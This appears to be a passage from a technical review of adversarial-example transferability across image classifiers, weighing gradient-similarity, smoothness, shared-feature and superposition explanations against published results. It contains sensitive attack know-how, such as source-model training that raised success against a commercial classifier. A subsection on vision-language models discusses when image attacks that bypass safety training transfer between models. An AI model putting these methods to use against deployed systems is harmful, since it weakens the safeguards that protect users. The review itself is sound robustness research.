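The ResNet-18 and VGG-16 show how loose the bound is. Suppose both models classify every clean image correctly and the attack always fools the source, so that α, γ_F and γ_G are zero. Set c_G to zero too, since Zhang and colleagues argue that it is small, and set c_F to ε, its largest possible value here. The bound then shrinks to

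1 − √(2 − 2S).

Using the average cosine of 0.141 instead of the lowest one, which also favours the bound, gives 1 − 1.31 = −0.31. The theorem then guarantees only a transfer rate above −31%, which places no constraint on the actual rate. In the experiments, PGD succeeded against VGG-16 42.3% of the time at an L∞ attack budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale and 71.4% at a budget of 8. The simplified bound is positive only when the cosine exceeds 0.5, and the cosine would have to be about 0.96 to guarantee 71.4%. A negative c_G would raise the bound, but c_G would have to be below −0.31ε to make it positive. Because c_G is a maximum over all images, every image would have to meet that condition.

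The bound helps identify what might affect transfer, but it can't predict these transfer rates, and actual transfer needn't rise when the bound does. The proof also has a gap, because it depends on the curvature at points between the original and perturbed images, whereas σ_F and σ_G cover only images from the data distribution. *TRS* avoids this gap by limiting how fast the gradient can change anywhere, but that makes its bound even looser.

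### When smoothness reduces transfer

*TRS* also gives an upper bound, which applies to targeted attacks when the attack budget is small enough for the denominator to be positive:

Pr(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / [ ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S̄)/2)) − βε² ].

ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on clean images, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss either model gives the attacker's chosen class before the attack. B is the greatest gradient length, β the fastest rate at which either gradient changes, and S̄ the highest gradient similarity.

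This example uses invented values of 0.1 for each average loss, 5 for ℓ_min and 1 for εB. When βε² is 0.5, the bound on transfer is 7% for perpendicular gradients and 8% for identical ones. When βε² is 2.5, the bounds are 25% and 40%. With these values, smoothness lowers the bound more than dissimilar gradients do.

This is compatible with the lower bound, in which a smoother source helps the attacker. Smoothness makes the gradient similarity measured at the original image a better guide to what happens further away, whether that similarity is high or low. For example, if two models are perfectly linear and have perpendicular gradients, an attack that follows the first model's gradient never changes the second model's loss, however far it goes. If the second model's loss is curved, its gradient can turn towards the attack after a short distance.

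Yang, Li and colleagues tested this by training ensembles whose members had dissimilar gradients. Under a direct PGD attack on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale, the ensemble classified none of the images correctly. When they also trained the members to be smooth, accuracy rose to 50.5%, compared with 37.1% for DVERGE. Attacks rarely transferred between members of the smooth ensemble, but they transferred readily between members of an ensemble trained with an earlier method that only made gradients less alike. However, the smoothness penalty also shrinks the members' gradients around each image, which makes each member harder to fool and may explain some of the fall in transfer.

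### Two trends that could produce a peak

Zhang and colleagues use similarity and smoothness to explain why transfer rises and then falls as the source's training budget grows. Near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is close to zero, the worst perturbation in adversarial training raises the loss by about

½ · σ · (training budget)².

Adversarial training penalises curvature, and raising the perturbation budget used in training from 0.01 to 0.1 makes the penalty 100 times heavier. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s fine-tuned on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, curvature fell steeply at small budgets and then levelled off, while gradient similarity to ordinary target models declined gradually. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transfer first rises because the source model quickly becomes smoother, and later falls because similarity keeps declining while smoothness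 improves little.

This is plausible, but a rising trend combined with a falling one can produce a peak almost anywhere, depending on how much weight each gets. Springer and colleagues' measure of similarity between representation layers is a closer match, because it rose and fell with transfer without being combined with another trend.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the declining similarity to training on inputs that differ from the ordinary data. They tested this with four common ways of altering training data. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels, Cutout hides part of an image, and label smoothing gives some probability to the wrong classes. They also tried two training methods that don't alter the data, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) and input-gradient regularisation, which adds the length of the loss gradient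 to the training loss.

The table shows how often PGD attacks succeeded against an ordinary VGG-16 at an L∞ budget of 8. The source models were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNette. The rows for altered data use the strongest of five settings.

| Training of the source | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 | Targeted, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
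| Ordinary | 94.4% | 71.4% | 32.7% | 28.7% |
| Mixup | 96.1% | 27.6% | 5.0% | 11.5% |
| CutMix | 95.9% | 15.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Cutout | 95.8% | 53.1% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| Label smoothing | 94.4% | 46.8% | 12.8% | 9.1% |
| Adversarial training | 94.3% | 82.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% |
| Input-gradient regularisation | 92.8% | 93.2% | 62.8% | 62.5% |
| SAM | 95.2% | 94.1% | 65.7% | 58.7% |
| SAM with a penalty on the gradients of the class scores | 95.2% | 96.6% | 77.6% | 76.6% |

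Every method that altered the data reduced transfer in these tests, with Cutout reducing it least. The three methods that changed the labels reduced gradient similarity most. Input-gradient regularisation made the source models smoother than SAM did, but attacks from SAM-trained models usually transferred better on CIFAR-10 and worse on ImageNette, so smoothness alone doesn't determine which method transfers better. Combining SAM with a penalty on input gradients worked best overall. One such combination raised the success rate of untargeted attacks on Alibaba Cloud's image classifier from 52.2% to 93.4% at an attack budget of 16.

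Across the sources, the correlation with success ranged from 0.59 to 0.92 for gradient similarity and from 0.41 to 0.77 for smoothness, depending on the target and attack budget. Together they accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation with smoothness rose from 0.61 to 0.77 as the attack budget grew from 4 to 16, while the correlation with similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.82. This makes sense because a larger attack moves the image further from the point where the gradients were compared. The exact correlations depend on which training methods the researchers included.

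### Are similar gradients just shared features?

In a linear model, shared features and gradient similarity describe the same quantity, so the two explanations make the same predictions. In the earlier example of slightly robust sources, the ordinary source and the target each used 100 equally weighted features and shared 50. The cosine between their gradients is 0.5, which equals the fraction of features they share. When the source drops its 50 private features, the cosine rises to 0.71.

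The two explanations also nearly agree on where the similarity comes from. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that models trained on the same data distribution have better-aligned gradients than models trained on different ones. Ilyas and colleagues argue that models trained on the same distribution learn the same features. Without some claim about the data, a gradient account measures the alignment but doesn't explain it. It also doesn't explain why a new network trained on wrongly labelled adversarial images can classify ordinary photographs.

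The linear example implies that slight robustness should increase gradient similarity, but Zhang and colleagues found no increase. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of a ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 was 0.139 when the ResNet-18 was slightly robust and 0.141 when it was ordinary. It was also 0.139 when the ResNet-18 was trained with input-gradient regularisation, although this raised the success rate of untargeted attacks from 71.4% to 93.2%. This is good evidence that something besides initial gradient similarity matters, and smoothness is the obvious candidate.

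Smoothing a network may also change the features it uses. To a first approximation, the worst L2 perturbation of size λ raises the loss by λ times the length of the gradient. Penalising that length is therefore nearly the same as adversarial training with a small budget, and should also discourage fragile features. SAM, too, has more than one effect. It raised the average cosine with VGG-16 to 0.196, but Crawford and colleagues found that it also reduced the share of adversarial bugs. Under either explanation, adversarial examples would transfer better from a network with fewer weaknesses that other networks don't share.

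### Keeping the source model fixed

Smoothing the attack without changing the source model's weights separates the explanations more cleanly. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with plain PGD and with a version that uses momentum and randomly transforms the image at each step. These changes average out small irregularities in the loss. At an attack budget of 16, untargeted success against DenseNet-121 was 37.6% with plain PGD and 75.3% with the modified version. Neither network's features changed between the tests, so how much their features overlap can't explain the difference.

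Shared features could still play a role despite this result. Much of plain PGD's perturbation may exploit peculiarities of the source model, whereas the smoothed attack may change more of the features the networks share. Shared features would then limit how well any attack can transfer, and smoothness would affect how close each attack gets to that limit. Researchers could test this by using both attacks on the same source model to build relabelled adversarial datasets, then training new networks on them. If a network learned more about ordinary images from the smoothed perturbations, smoothness would be helping the attack find useful features, but if those perturbations only transferred better, smoothness would have a separate effect.

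A smoother source model can also be worse at a small attack budget and better at a larger one. Against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, untargeted attacks from a ResNet-18 with input-gradient regularisation succeeded 63.7% of the time at a budget of 4, compared with 70.7% from an ordinary ResNet-18. At a budget of 8, the regularised model did better, with 96.9% against 93.0%. Smoothness easily explains this reversal, since a reliable gradient helps more over a longer distance. The linear example of shared features can't produce it without an extra assumption, such as that fragile features saturate.

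### Better generalisation, worse transfer

On CIFAR-10, strong Mixup and CutMix gave the highest test accuracies in the table but the lowest transfer. This fits poorly with a simple version of the shared-feature explanation. If useful features come from the data distribution, one might expect the networks that generalise best to rely on them most, and so their adversarial examples to transfer best.

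But a model can be accurate without using the same features as another model. CutMix often hides part of an object, which may push a network towards features that ordinary networks neglect. Some results on Mixup support this idea. A Mixup-trained ResNet-18 had an average cosine of 0.035 with an ordinary VGG-16 and 0.160 with a Mixup-trained VGG-16. The second figure is slightly higher than the cosine between two ordinary networks.

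Yet the Mixup-trained ResNet-18 fooled the Mixup-trained VGG-16 less often (54.4%) than an ordinary ResNet-18 did (69.3%), even though the ordinary network's gradients were less similar to the VGG-16's (cosine 0.038). Mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 networks less smooth, which could explain why attacks made on them transferred less well despite the similar gradients. Comparing rebuilt images from Mixup-trained and ordinary networks would help show whether their features differ as much as their gradients do.

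Augmentation may also explain part of vision transformers' reputation as poor sources of transferable adversarial examples, because their usual training includes Mixup. Plain PGD examples made on a ViT-B/16 trained from scratch with SAM fooled DenseNet-121 69.9% of the time, compared with 37.6% for examples made on the ordinary version, although the SAM model was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%). The ordinary version also had large-scale pretraining, so Mixup isn't the only difference.

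### Recent work

Recent studies have mostly developed one of the two accounts without testing it against the other. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists gradient similarity and non-robust features as separate explanations and notes conflicting results on whether adversarial examples in flatter regions of the loss transfer better. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) derives a new bound on the gap between an attack's effect on source models and on target models. In one form of the bound, the source models need to resemble the targets only in their average pattern of vulnerability. Shared features could produce such a pattern, but the theory doesn't require them.

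*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports a result similar to Demontis and colleagues' finding on complexity. The researchers varied how strongly CLIP models were biased toward simple functions, then generated adversarial examples on one model and tested them on another. On CIFAR-10, examples from the models with the strongest bias transferred best. An intermediate setting was an exception, which the paper suggests may be due to the source model's greater robustness. Since the setting changes which spatial frequencies a model is biased toward, it probably changes both the model's features and its smoothness.

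*Defense That Attacks* used maps made with integrated gradients to link better transfer to recognisable parts of objects. This method averages a model's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. A smoother model could produce cleaner maps even if it used the same features, so the maps can't rule out smoothness as the cause of the better transfer.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues combine the two explanations in their 2026 study of defended models. For each image, they mark every pixel as having a positive, negative or near-zero gradient, and compare these maps between models. They recommend a source model whose sensitive pixels form a compact set, because its perturbations are then more likely to fall where related models are also sensitive. They treat the overlap as a shared vulnerability, but they measure it with gradients, so a match between two maps fits both explanations equally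 well.

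## How transfer depends on architecture and training objective

Researchers know a model's architecture and training objective before they attack it, so they can use both to test explanations of transfer without circular reasoning. If shared features cause transfer, adversarial examples should transfer less between designs that learn different features. Transfer does vary greatly between designs, but so do pretraining, image size and the effectiveness of the attack, which could also explain the variation.

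### Transformers and convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, so its early layers respond to neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other using self-attention. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* measured transfer among vision transformers, conventional ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models. BiT models are also ResNets, but they first train on a much larger collection of photographs.

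For each pair of models, the researchers took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, ran three untargeted attacks and reported the highest transfer rate. The L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 was 0.031, about 8 on the 0–255 scale. These are the results for one pair from each family and the corresponding pairs between families:

| Source model | Target: ViT-L-16 | Target: BiT-50 | Target: ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|---|
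| ViT-B-16 | 88.9% | 43.4% | 13.9% |
| BiT-101 | 13.7% | 75.9% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 22.3% | 83.6% |

Attacks transferred far better within model families than between them. PGD fooled every model on at least 98% of images when applied to it directly.

The pattern has exceptions. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of about 16, only 24.9% of adversarial examples transferred from BiT-50 to the much larger BiT-152, and 28.0% transferred in the opposite direction. By comparison, 55.3% transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 to BiT-50.

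Pretraining may explain part of the pattern. BiT-50 and ResNet-164 are both convolutional, yet on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made on the transformer fooled BiT-50 about twice as often as those made on ResNet-164. The transformers and BiT models were pretrained on the same kind of large photograph collection, and Bortsova and colleagues found that shared pretraining can greatly increase transfer. On ImageNet, where the ordinary ResNets had also trained on a large photograph collection, their adversarial examples fooled BiT-50 more often than the transformers' did.

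Image size also affects transfer. Attacks on a version of ViT-L-16 that takes images 224 pixels wide fooled a 512-pixel version 64.5% of the time, and 43.4% transferred in the other direction. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which differ in depth but not in image size, the rates were 86.7% and 89.4%. Resizing an image can destroy fine patterns in the perturbation, so some of the failure to transfer may have little to do with what the models learned.

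### Which design choices matter

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers. They excluded models with extra training data or unusual image sizes and kept only those with accuracies between 79% and 83%, which removes some of these complications. They scored the similarity of two models as

log( 100 × average of the transfer rates in the two directions ),

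using PGD with an L∞ budget of 8 and counting only images that both models first classified correctly. They then described each model by 13 design components and trained a regression model to predict the similarity of a pair from the components in which the two differed.

The best predictor of similarity between models was their basic architecture, which was either a convolutional network, a transformer, or a network that mixes image patches using fully connected layers. The design of the input layer and the image resolution mattered about as much as normalisation, activation function or attention. Depthwise convolution, a form of convolution that uses less computation, made little difference.

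When Hwang and colleagues grouped the models by similarity, the groups did not always match basic architecture types such as convolutional network and transformer. ConvNeXt-T is convolutional but fell into the same group as the transformer Swin-T. Both start by dividing the image into patches of 4 by 4 pixels. A vision transformer with 32-pixel patches fell into a group made up mostly of convolutional networks, while one with 16-pixel patches fell into a different group.

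This score can't explain transfer, because it is itself a transfer rate. The association with design components avoids that circularity, since a model's components are known before transfer is measured, but it has several possible causes. The input layer might influence which features a network learns, or it might filter out certain perturbations. Training recipes might also contribute, since models with similar components often have similar recipes, and Zhang and colleagues found that adding Mixup to a recipe can sharply reduce transfer.

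Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested more unusual designs. Spiking networks send discrete pulses between units instead of continuous values. The dynamic networks in the study look at a shrunken image first, then at cropped parts of the full image until they are confident. The researchers used an L∞ budget of 16 and divided by the number of examples that fooled the source model. These are their results for plain PGD:

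| Target model | Source: ResNet-50 | Source: ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 49.0% | 11.4% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 12.2% | 7.8% |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 3.8% | 57.6% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| Spiking ResNet-34 | 53.8% | 57.3% |
| Dynamic network based on ResNet-50 | 7.7% | 7.9% |

The dynamic network is built from a ResNet-50, yet examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fooled it. Image scale is a likely reason, because shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine perturbations. An attack that blurs the gradient to produce coarser perturbations raised the transfer rate to the dynamic network to 23.7%. Against VGG-16, the same attack had a lower transfer rate than PGD, 31.2% compared with 40.9%.

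Yu and colleagues suggest that Inception-v3 resists transferred attacks because of its unusual convolutions. But Inception-v3 also takes images 299 pixels wide, whereas the other models take 224, so resizing could be responsible for the resistance.

The sensitivity of transfer to image scale partly fits the shared-feature explanation. A network given only a shrunken image can't use patterns finer than that image's pixels, so its features differ from those of a network given the full image. However, two networks may use the same coarse pattern while an attack on one changes mostly fine detail. Transfer would then be low even though the networks share a feature.

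### Weak attacks can hide shared weaknesses

Low transfer from transformers may also be due to the attack. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers*, argue that the usual attacks use too little of what a transformer has learned. A vision transformer processes an image in a series of blocks. Each block adds information to a list of numbers called the class token, and the classifier uses only the token's final version.

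The researchers applied the classifier to the class token after every block and attacked all the resulting predictions at once. They also tried adding small trained layers that made the earlier tokens easier for the classifier to use. The table shows how often a momentum-based attack on the transformer DeiT-B changed another model's prediction, with an L∞ budget of 16:

| Attack on DeiT-B | ResNet-152 | ViT-L |
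|---|---|---|
| Final prediction only | 44.7% | 57.5% |
| Predictions from every block | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Every block, with added layers | 70.2% | 81.3% |

Attacking every block didn't change DeiT-B's weights, so a change in its features can't explain the improvement. The added layers required new training, so the further gain is harder to interpret. With the usual attack, adversarial examples from DeiT-B transferred to ResNet-152 no better than those from DeiT-T, which has about a seventeenth as many parameters. With the full method, DeiT-B reached 70.2% and DeiT-T 54.0%. The larger transformer had apparently learned more that was useful for transfer than the usual attack exploited.

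In Naseer and colleagues' experiments, every version of the attack still worked better on the other transformer than on the convolutional network. Their results therefore don't support their claim that the low transfer is due entirely to poor attacks.

Success rates in the opposite direction vary even more. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, examples made on the same ResNet-50 with the same perturbation budget of 16 caused a vision transformer to misclassify between 7.5% and 90.6% of images, depending on the attack. The basic many-step attack had the lowest rate, and adding momentum raised it to 14.5%. An attack that searches for flat regions of the loss reached 68.4%. OPS, which combines many random transformations and perturbations, had the highest rate. These rates include images that the transformer already misclassified before the attack, but those images can't explain such a wide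 range.

A transfer rate from one basic attack is therefore poor evidence of how much two architectures have in common. Perturbation size still matters, since OPS lost most of its effect on other architectures when Wang, Zheng and colleagues reduced the perturbation budget to 4.

A single perturbation can also fool two dissimilar models when the attacker uses both models' gradients. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* combined the gradients of a ViT and a BiT model and tested the attack on a system that picked one of the two at random for each image. The attack succeeded 91.8% of the time on ImageNet. Because that is the average of the two models' error rates, at least 83.6% of the perturbations must have fooled both models. But these perturbations may have combined a separate pattern for each model, as an attacker had to do on the altered digits of Tramèr and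 colleagues, so the result doesn't show that the models share features.

### Did the explanation predict these differences?

According to the shared-feature explanation, architecture affects transfer by influencing which non-robust features a network learns. However, Ilyas and colleagues write in their introduction that "any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features", without mentioning architecture. Taken literally, this implies that adversarial examples should transfer well between ResNets and transformers, but those made with standard attacks don't.

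The same paper also includes the comparison of five architectures, so its explanation of transfer already allowed for differences between architectures before the transformer results. But it did not imply that transformers would learn different features from ResNets, or that one BiT model would resist attacks from another. In these cases, the explanation is an interpretation of results that were already known.

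Researchers could use the shared-feature explanation to predict transfer if they first measured how well other models learn the source model's non-robust features. They could build a relabelled adversarial dataset with a ResNet-50, train several transformers on it, and test them on ordinary images. They would then predict that the transformers with the highest accuracy, when trained on ordinary photographs instead, would be fooled most often by adversarial examples made with the ResNet-50. The transformers would need the same pretraining and image size. A transformer might still be able to learn a ResNet's features when nothing else predicts the label, but rely on other features when it trains on ordinary photographs. Comparing reconstructed images would help to detect this.

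### When transfer works better in one direction

Transfer rates between two models often differ by direction, even though the overlap between their features is the same in both directions. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made against ViT-L-16 fooled BiT-50 42.5% of the time, while those made against BiT-50 fooled ViT-L-16 5.7% of the time. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, 10.2% of examples transferred from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50 and 2.3% in the opposite direction. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) tested 18 ImageNet models and found that VGG-16's examples transferred well to Inception-v2, but Inception-v2's transferred poorly to VGG-16.

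*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) notes that this asymmetry in transfer seems to contradict explanations based on similar decision boundaries, because similarity is symmetrical. Gradient similarity has the same problem. In the linear approximation of Demontis and colleagues, the cosine between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so any difference must come from the gradients' lengths or from how much each model's loss must rise before the model misclassifies an input.

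The shared-feature explanation can account for asymmetric transfer in at least two ways. One model's features may be a subset of the other's, as in the earlier linear example, or one model may be more robust. Another invented example shows how to distinguish these two cases. Each brittle coordinate has a weight of 1 and averages 0.05 in favour of the correct class, and the L∞ budget is 0.1.

In one version, model A uses 100 brittle coordinates and model B uses 25 of the same ones. In the other version, each model uses 100 brittle coordinates, 70 of them shared, and A also uses a robust coordinate with an average of 3. A negative score means that the model makes a mistake:

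| Cause of the asymmetry | Budget needed to fool A directly | Budget needed to fool B directly | B's score on A's examples | A's score on B's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B uses a subset of A's features | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| A is more robust than B | 0.079 | 0.05 | −2 | 1 |

In both versions, adversarial examples transfer from model A to model B but never from B to A. Attacking each model directly identifies the cause, because the two models are equally vulnerable when one merely uses a subset of the other's features.

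Some evidence supports unequal robustness as an explanation for asymmetric transfer. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) trained pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks, from the same random starting weights. Transfer was much more symmetrical when the gradients of the two models' correct-class scores had similar lengths. A curve based on the second model's gradient length closely fitted the transfer rates (R² = 0.93). But networks with the same design and starting weights probably share many features, so this result may not extend to dissimilar architectures.

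In a study by Yu and colleagues, a spiking ResNet-34 misclassified more than half the adversarial examples from both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, although examples made on either of those models rarely fooled the other. Yu and colleagues attribute this to spiking units, whose output can change a lot after a tiny change in the input. The study did not require the spiking networks to classify the original images correctly, so the attack may not have caused some of these errors.

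*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* found that attacks transferred better on tasks where the models were less accurate, possibly because a less accurate model is often already close to making a mistake. This can't be a general rule, because the ResNet-56 tested against the transformers was less accurate than all of them and still resisted most of the attacks transferred from them.

BiT-50's asymmetry is harder to explain. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples generated on BiT-50 fooled the six models outside its family 7.0% of the time on average, while examples generated on those six fooled BiT-50 42.1% of the time. If this were because BiT-50 uses a subset of the other models' features, its features would have to lie largely within those of both the transformers and the ordinary ResNets. It seems more likely that BiT-50 is unusually easy to fool or that attacks generated on it are unusually poor.

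The direct attacks don't clearly show which model is more robust. PGD fooled both BiT-50 and ViT-L-16 on almost every image, so its budget was too large to reveal a difference. A one-step attack fooled BiT-50 34.0% of the time and ViT-L-16 43.7% of the time. BiT-50 may be slightly harder to fool, but a one-step attack also does badly when the loss is sharply curved. Sharp curvature would make BiT-50 a poor source of transferable examples for reasons that the feature example doesn't include. Measuring the smallest successful perturbation for each model, and repeating the transfer test with a smoother attack, would help separate these possibilities.

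### Models trained for different purposes

A network's training objective might influence its features even more than its architecture does. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised training, which uses class labels, with three methods that don't. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. Masked-image training teaches a network to fill in hidden patches of an image, and a diffusion model learns to remove added noise.

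They first tested whether non-robust features taken from a supervised network were useful to the other methods. They rebuilt images from the supervised network's representations, much as in the earlier tests of shared features, but limited each change to an L2 norm of 0.5 and labelled each rebuilt image with the goal image's class. They then used each of the four methods to train a network on these images, fitted a linear classifier to the network's representations and tested the classifier on ordinary images.

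To make the methods comparable, Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the same method's accuracy after training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust features retained 43.3% of natural accuracy with contrastive learning and 30.7% with the worst of the four methods. Robust features retained at least 79.1% with every method. On Tiny-ImageNet, a small-image version of ImageNet, the non-robust features retained 64.5% with supervised training and 14.1% with the diffusion model. The researchers conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

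The comparison is biased against methods that don't use labels. A perturbed photograph still clearly shows its original object, and only the label trains a network to use the faint perturbation. A network that learns without labels will naturally represent the visible object. Noise and heavy image alterations during training may also hide the perturbation. The perturbation may therefore contain real information about the class even when accuracy is poor.

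An additional experiment avoids part of this problem. The researchers took non-robust features from each of the label-free networks and built them into images that began as random noise, so no visible object competed with them. New CIFAR-10 networks then reached these accuracies, where guessing would give 10%:

| Features taken from | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
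| Contrastive network | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked-image network | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion model | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Supervised training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the labels, yet the supervised network learned little from features that gave a contrastive network 60.0% accuracy. This is better evidence than the masked-image result that training objectives affect which features a network can use. The masked-image result is less clear because contrastive learning did almost as well with the masked-image features as masked-image training did.

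Li and colleagues also measured transfer on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 4. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised ResNet, DenseNet and Inception networks but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even between a supervised ResNet and a contrastive one. They infer that training method matters much more than architecture. That may be true among convolutional networks, but all the supervised models were convolutional. The masked-image network was a transformer and the diffusion model had a third design, so training method and architecture changed together in those cases.

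The attack's objective also affected the results. Attacking images with the contrastive training loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. An attack that pushed an image's representation away from the original's reduced it to 33.2%, and an attack on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between training methods is not absolute.

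The findings partly support the shared-feature explanation of transfer, although the paper's title suggests a challenge to it. Networks that learned little from each other's non-robust features also rarely fooled each other. But the findings do challenge the breadth of the claim that separately trained models learn the same features. To do so, networks may need similar training objectives as well as the same photographs.

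Adversarial examples can also transfer between models trained with different objectives. Those made on slightly robust ResNets can fool CLIP, for example. Naseer and colleagues found that attacks on the classifier DeiT-B also harmed DETR, an object detector. DETR's mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 38.5 to 22.9 under their usual momentum attack and to 16.9 when they attacked every block with the added layers. Both tasks depend on recognising objects, so they may encourage similar features despite their different losses.

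### Models that combine images and language

Large vision-language models pass an image through a vision encoder, a projector that converts the encoder's output for the language model, and the language model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that differences in these three parts complicate transfer. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that image perturbations work mainly by altering the vision encoder's features, even when the attacker computes them using both the encoder and the language model.

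If the encoder is the main weak point, the shared-feature explanation implies that attacks should transfer best between systems whose encoders use similar features. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* puts more emphasis on how the language model represents the image. It tries to explain why two earlier studies failed to transfer image attacks that bypass a model's safety training, even though text attacks with the same aim do transfer. The paper proposes that an image acts on the language model like a change to its internal representations, which differ between models. In its experiments, these image attacks could transfer when the models' representations after the projector were closely aligned.

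These failures are compatible with the high success rates that Nie and colleagues reported against commercial models. Making a model misinterpret a picture is a different goal from bypassing its safety training, and attacks with more specific goals tend to transfer less.

Two systems that use the same vision encoder have identical visual features, so they provide little evidence about whether separately trained networks learn the same features. Systems whose encoders were trained separately, on similar images and with the same objective, would be a better test.

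## Superposition as a source of shared weaknesses

Attacks might also transfer because features interfere with each other in similar ways in separately trained networks. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so changing the strength of one feature also changes the measured strength of others. If two networks arrange their features similarly, the same perturbation can exploit the overlaps in both, even if it contains no useful information about the wrong class they predict.

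In research on superposition, a "feature" is any property that a network represents along a direction, such as whether an image contains a dog. Such a feature doesn't have to predict the label.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents three features, with values a₁, a₂ and a₃, along these directions of length 1:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, 0.71).

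The layer's state is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The network reads each feature by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. The overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions, which is 0 for the first two features and 0.71 between the third and each of the others. The reading for the third feature is therefore

a₃ + 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂.

The last two terms are interference. Raising the first two features by 0.1 each raises the third reading by 0.14, although the third feature has not changed. Interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that most are zero on any ordinary input. For example, if only the first feature is active, its reading is still the highest.

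Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compare this arrangement with one in which v₃ is (0.71, −0.71). To see why the difference matters, let each feature be the evidence for one class, and let the network predict the class with the highest reading. In this invented case, a perturbation adds 0.15 to the evidence for class 2:

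| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 1 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Evidence after the attack | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Readings with v₃ = (0.71, 0.71), before | 1 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| Readings with v₃ = (0.71, 0.71), after | 1 | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Readings with v₃ = (0.71, −0.71), before | 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Readings with v₃ = (0.71, −0.71), after | 1 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Class 1 still has the most evidence after the attack, but a network with the original arrangement now predicts class 3, for which there is no evidence. Any other network with that arrangement would make the same mistake, while a network with the alternative arrangement still gives the right answer.

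### Superposition and robustness

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first linked superposition to adversarial vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended its experiments in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their small networks compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructed them. Such networks represent more features when each one is rarely active, so they could vary superposition by changing how often features were active.

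Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to L2 attacks on the reconstruction. With the attack from the 2022 paper, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Adversarial training reduced superposition in these networks and often left them more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of features are more vulnerable than others.

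Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with L2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activity from a few directions in a large dictionary. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could not think of another explanation, but one possibility is that a robust network's activity varies mainly along a few directions, which would make it easier to rebuild even if no features overlapped.

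They also found that PGD raised the average number of active dictionary features near the end of the network from 126 to 351, while the one-step attack barely changed it (128). Interference could cause the increase under PGD, but so could an attack that adds many non-robust features of another class.

The ResNet-18 experiments test only whether robustness affects superposition. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether reducing it would make the network more robust. They also didn't measure transfer.

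### Why adversarial training reduces superposition

The missing test matters because adversarial training could reduce superposition as a side effect. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, August 2026) used the same kind of small network and found that adversarial training made it represent fewer features. Superposition fell because fewer features had to fit into the same 20 dimensions.

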